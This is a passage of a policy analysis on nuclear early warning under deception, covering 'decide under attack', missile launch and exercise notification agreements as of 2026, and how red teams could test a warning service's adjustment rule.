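When the evidence is doubtful, the defender can take a reversible step and use the time to learn more. Copple argues that American military plans should use ambiguous signs of an opponent's readiness instead of depending on unmistakable warning. That is good advice where action is easy to reverse. On the morning of the Pearl Harbor attack, radar operators on Oahu detected aircraft approaching at 7:02, about an hour before the bombs fell. The officer on duty assumed they were American bombers arriving from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them. He did not radio the aircraft to check, though this would have been worth doing even if he had thought an attack very unlikely.

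If protective steps are less burdensome, the defender can act at a lower threshold and is harder to lull. If the invented defender acts at a posterior of 10% instead of 50%, it needs evidence only a ninth as strong. The opponent would then need 172 staged alerts instead of twelve, or five quiet months instead of two, to make evidence of strength 20 insufficient. Taiwan moved in this direction when it began tracking many Chinese flights with missile units instead of sending fighters. But a lower threshold also makes a feigned crisis easier, because the defender would act on almost any warning. The opponent could exhaust the defender that way, and the repeated protective steps might alarm the opponent.

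*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to the decision to launch nuclear missiles. American policy lets the president launch after a warning but before any enemy warhead has landed, which is called launch under attack. The paper recommends replacing this option with "decide under attack", proposed by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. In the meantime, other sensors or the impact of the first warheads would show whether the attack was real. If it was real and killed the president, the forces would still have their order.

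The proposal addresses two kinds of deception. An opponent might insert false data to hide real missiles, which would leave the president less time, or a third party might invent missiles to start a war between others. Falcone and colleagues think a nuclear rival is more likely to do the first and a terrorist group or smaller state the second. In either case, a delayed order gives the president less reason to hurry. The prior also matters less, because the president no longer has to guess before the evidence is complete. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American missiles in silos would probably survive a first strike, so the United States would lose less by waiting than its Cold War planners feared.

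The delayed order can be cancelled only while a cancellation can get through. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake an attack convincingly on several systems, wait for the president to give the order and then cut communications. They reply that the delay leaves time to find another channel, and that more channels would be working because no real attack had damaged them. This reply is reasonable but not decisive, because an adversary able to deceive several sensors might also have prepared to block several channels. A safer design would require a second order before any launch, but then a real attack that destroyed the command system could prevent retaliation, which the delayed order was meant to ensure.

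Preparations to retaliate may also look like preparations to strike first. Falcone and colleagues suggest readying submarines and land-based missiles while keeping bombers on the ground, to limit escalation if the warning is false. Unlike bombers, missiles in silos and submarines already at sea can prepare with few visible signs. Keeping bombers on the ground leaves the defender somewhat less protected, because they are easy targets there.

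### Notices of launches and exercises

States can help each other's warning services by announcing missile launches and exercises beforehand. Suppose states announce 95% of their peaceful long-range launches, and an attacker would falsely announce its launch as a test one time in ten. An attacking launch is then 18 times as likely as a peaceful one to be unannounced, and only about a tenth as likely to be announced. The defender can also leave announced launches out of its count of false alerts, so an opponent can't manipulate the adjustment rule with announced tests. It would have to launch without notice, which would draw attention each time.

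The benefit depends on how many states take part. If states announced only half of their peaceful launches, an unannounced launch would have a strength of just 1.8.

| Agreement | What states announce | Notice | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | Every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, with the launch and impact areas | 24 hours | Operating |
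| US–Soviet exercise agreement, 1989 | One major exercise a year involving heavy bombers | 14 days | Unclear |
| Vienna Document, 2011 version | Exercises with at least 9,000 troops, with foreign observers from 13,000 | 42 days | In force, but barely working between Russia and the West |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missile and space launches | No fixed deadline | Operating without China |

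The 1988 agreement has outlasted the treaty limits on the weapons. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). But both countries have continued to exchange launch notices under the older agreement, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). When Russia tested its Sarmat missile in May, the Kremlin's spokesman confirmed that it had notified the United States and others, as TASS reported in *Russia notified US, other countries of Sarmat tests*. The notices go through a risk reduction centre that works automatically, so they don't depend on the current state of relations.

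It is harder to tell whether the 1989 agreement still operates. Russia notified the United States of Grom, its annual nuclear exercise, in October 2022, during the war in Ukraine. A State Department spokesman said then that such notices "reduce the risks of misperception". However, the American officials cited in TRT World's *Russia notifies US of expected 'Grom' nuclear drills* said that Russia had to announce the missile launches under New START, which has since expired. The 1988 agreement still covers the launches in such an exercise, but the exercise as a whole may not be covered by any agreement that both sides observe.

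China fired what appeared to be a submarine-launched missile into the Pacific on 6 July 2026, according to Adnkronos' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026). It had told several countries beforehand, but the State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours ahead and gave too little detail. In August, 41 governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of every such launch. In their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Finnish Foreign Ministry, 2026), they asked for the general class of missile, the time window, the launch area and the direction.

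China's ambassador rejected the statement as political, saying that China had given its notices voluntarily and that neither this practice nor the Hague Code bound it. China isn't among the code's 145 subscribers, but it exchanges launch notices with Russia, as India does with Pakistan. Russia dismissed the call too, but RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reports that, according to the foreign ministry, Russia sends such notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis. The largest gap in notification is therefore between the United States and China. American crews can compare a Russian launch with a notice that follows an agreed form, but for a Chinese launch they may have only a few hours' warning and few details.

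Notices of troop exercises have broken down much further. The OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011), which binds the organization's 57 states politically but not legally, mainly provides for a yearly exchange of military data, advance notice and observation of large exercises, and inspections. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, still listed it among the agreements in force on 1 January 2026. But Russia announced in early 2022 that it would stop hosting inspections, citing Covid-19, and invaded Ukraine soon afterwards. By April 2023 it had also stopped sharing data about its forces, though it did not renounce the document, according to Rosa Hernández (2023).

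Some cooperation continued around Zapad-2025, a joint exercise by Russia and Belarus. According to Belarus.by (2025), an official website, Belarus notified the other members in 2024 and later invited all of them to send observers. Diplomats quoted by TASS complained that NATO and EU members ignored the invitation. If so, Western governments gave up an easy chance to check the exercise, though they may have thought Belarus would show observers only what it wanted them to see.

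Even a correct notice can mislead. Egypt announced the exercise Tahrir 41 in 1973 and attacked on its sixth day. Large exercises bring together troops who could also invade, so a defender shouldn't discount them just because the exercise was announced. A missile notice is harder to abuse because it describes a launch from one area in one direction, and any other launch contradicts it. A defender can therefore safely discount a single missile that matches its notice.

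The 42-day rule in the Vienna Document also exempts exercises held without advance warning to the troops involved, so a state that wants to stage alerts can describe any sudden movement as a readiness check.

When Russian forces gathered near Ukraine in 2021, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask what they were doing. Russia refused to answer and denied that it had to, though it accepted a Swiss inspection in two border regions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023). Such a refusal should raise the defender's prior probability of attack only a little, because Russia might have refused whether or not it planned to invade.

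These notices help only if they reach the people watching the sensors. Norway announced its 1995 research rocket in advance, but by most accounts the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. Software could remove that weakness by automatically comparing each detected launch with the notices, provided an opponent couldn't insert a false notice to hide an attack.

### Testing a rule against people who know it

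A red team is a group that plays the opponent in order to find weaknesses. To test an adjustment rule, it should have the complete rule, including any software and the current settings. A rule that holds up under those conditions doesn't depend on secrecy. The test could run as follows:

1. Reviewers who did not write the rule give the red team a budget, for example a year of simulated time, twenty staged alerts and one feigned crisis. More convincing activity uses up more of the budget.
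2. The red team plans several campaigns. In some it tries to get an attack past the defender, and in others it tries to provoke a response when there is no attack. Some simulated years contain nothing but ordinary noise.
3. Crews apply the rule to the simulated data without knowing which kind of year it is.
4. The reviewers record the missed attacks, the needless responses and the smallest budget that was enough to defeat the rule.
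5. A second red team, which sees only what a foreign government could observe, attempts the same thing. The gap between the two teams' results measures how much secrecy is worth.

A team that knows the details can find faults that are not apparent from the general description. Suppose the invented defender's software applies the floor only when it reports the prior, and keeps halving the stored odds. After six quiet months it reports 5%, as it should, but the stored odds are 1 to 576. If a real crisis then multiplies those odds by 10, they rise only to about 1 to 58. That is still below the floor, so the required strength stays at 19. If the software had also applied the floor to the stored odds, the crisis would have raised the prior to the ceiling and lowered the required strength to 3. An opponent could exploit this fault by waiting half a year and then preparing openly.

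The red team should also look for combined attacks, such as staging alerts while slowly poisoning a detector's baseline, because testing the rule and the detector separately would miss them.

Simulated data are the weakest part of any such test. Real launches are too rare to train warning software on, as Falcone and colleagues point out, so designers have to simulate them from intelligence about foreign missiles. Software trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misjudge a new North Korean one. If the test is built from the same intelligence, the software will pass because the test resembles its training data. The red team therefore needs to include missiles and attack patterns that the designers did not expect. Crews who see the software correctly report "no attack" every day also come to trust it more than its record justifies, especially if they can't see the raw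 data. A short test with frequent alarms won't reproduce that habit.

A good result from a red-team test should give only moderate confidence. If a red team fails in all of thirty independent campaigns, its true chance of success per campaign could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Red-team members also have less time and less at stake than a government planning a war.

Defenders can also ignore a successful red team. Copple notes that American war games before 1941 began with a carrier air attack on Pearl Harbor by the team playing Japan. In December 1940 Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval forces in Hawaii, warned the navy's leaders that a war would probably start that way, yet the attack a year later still surprised the navy. A warning service should therefore decide before the test which results will require a change to the rule and who must make it.
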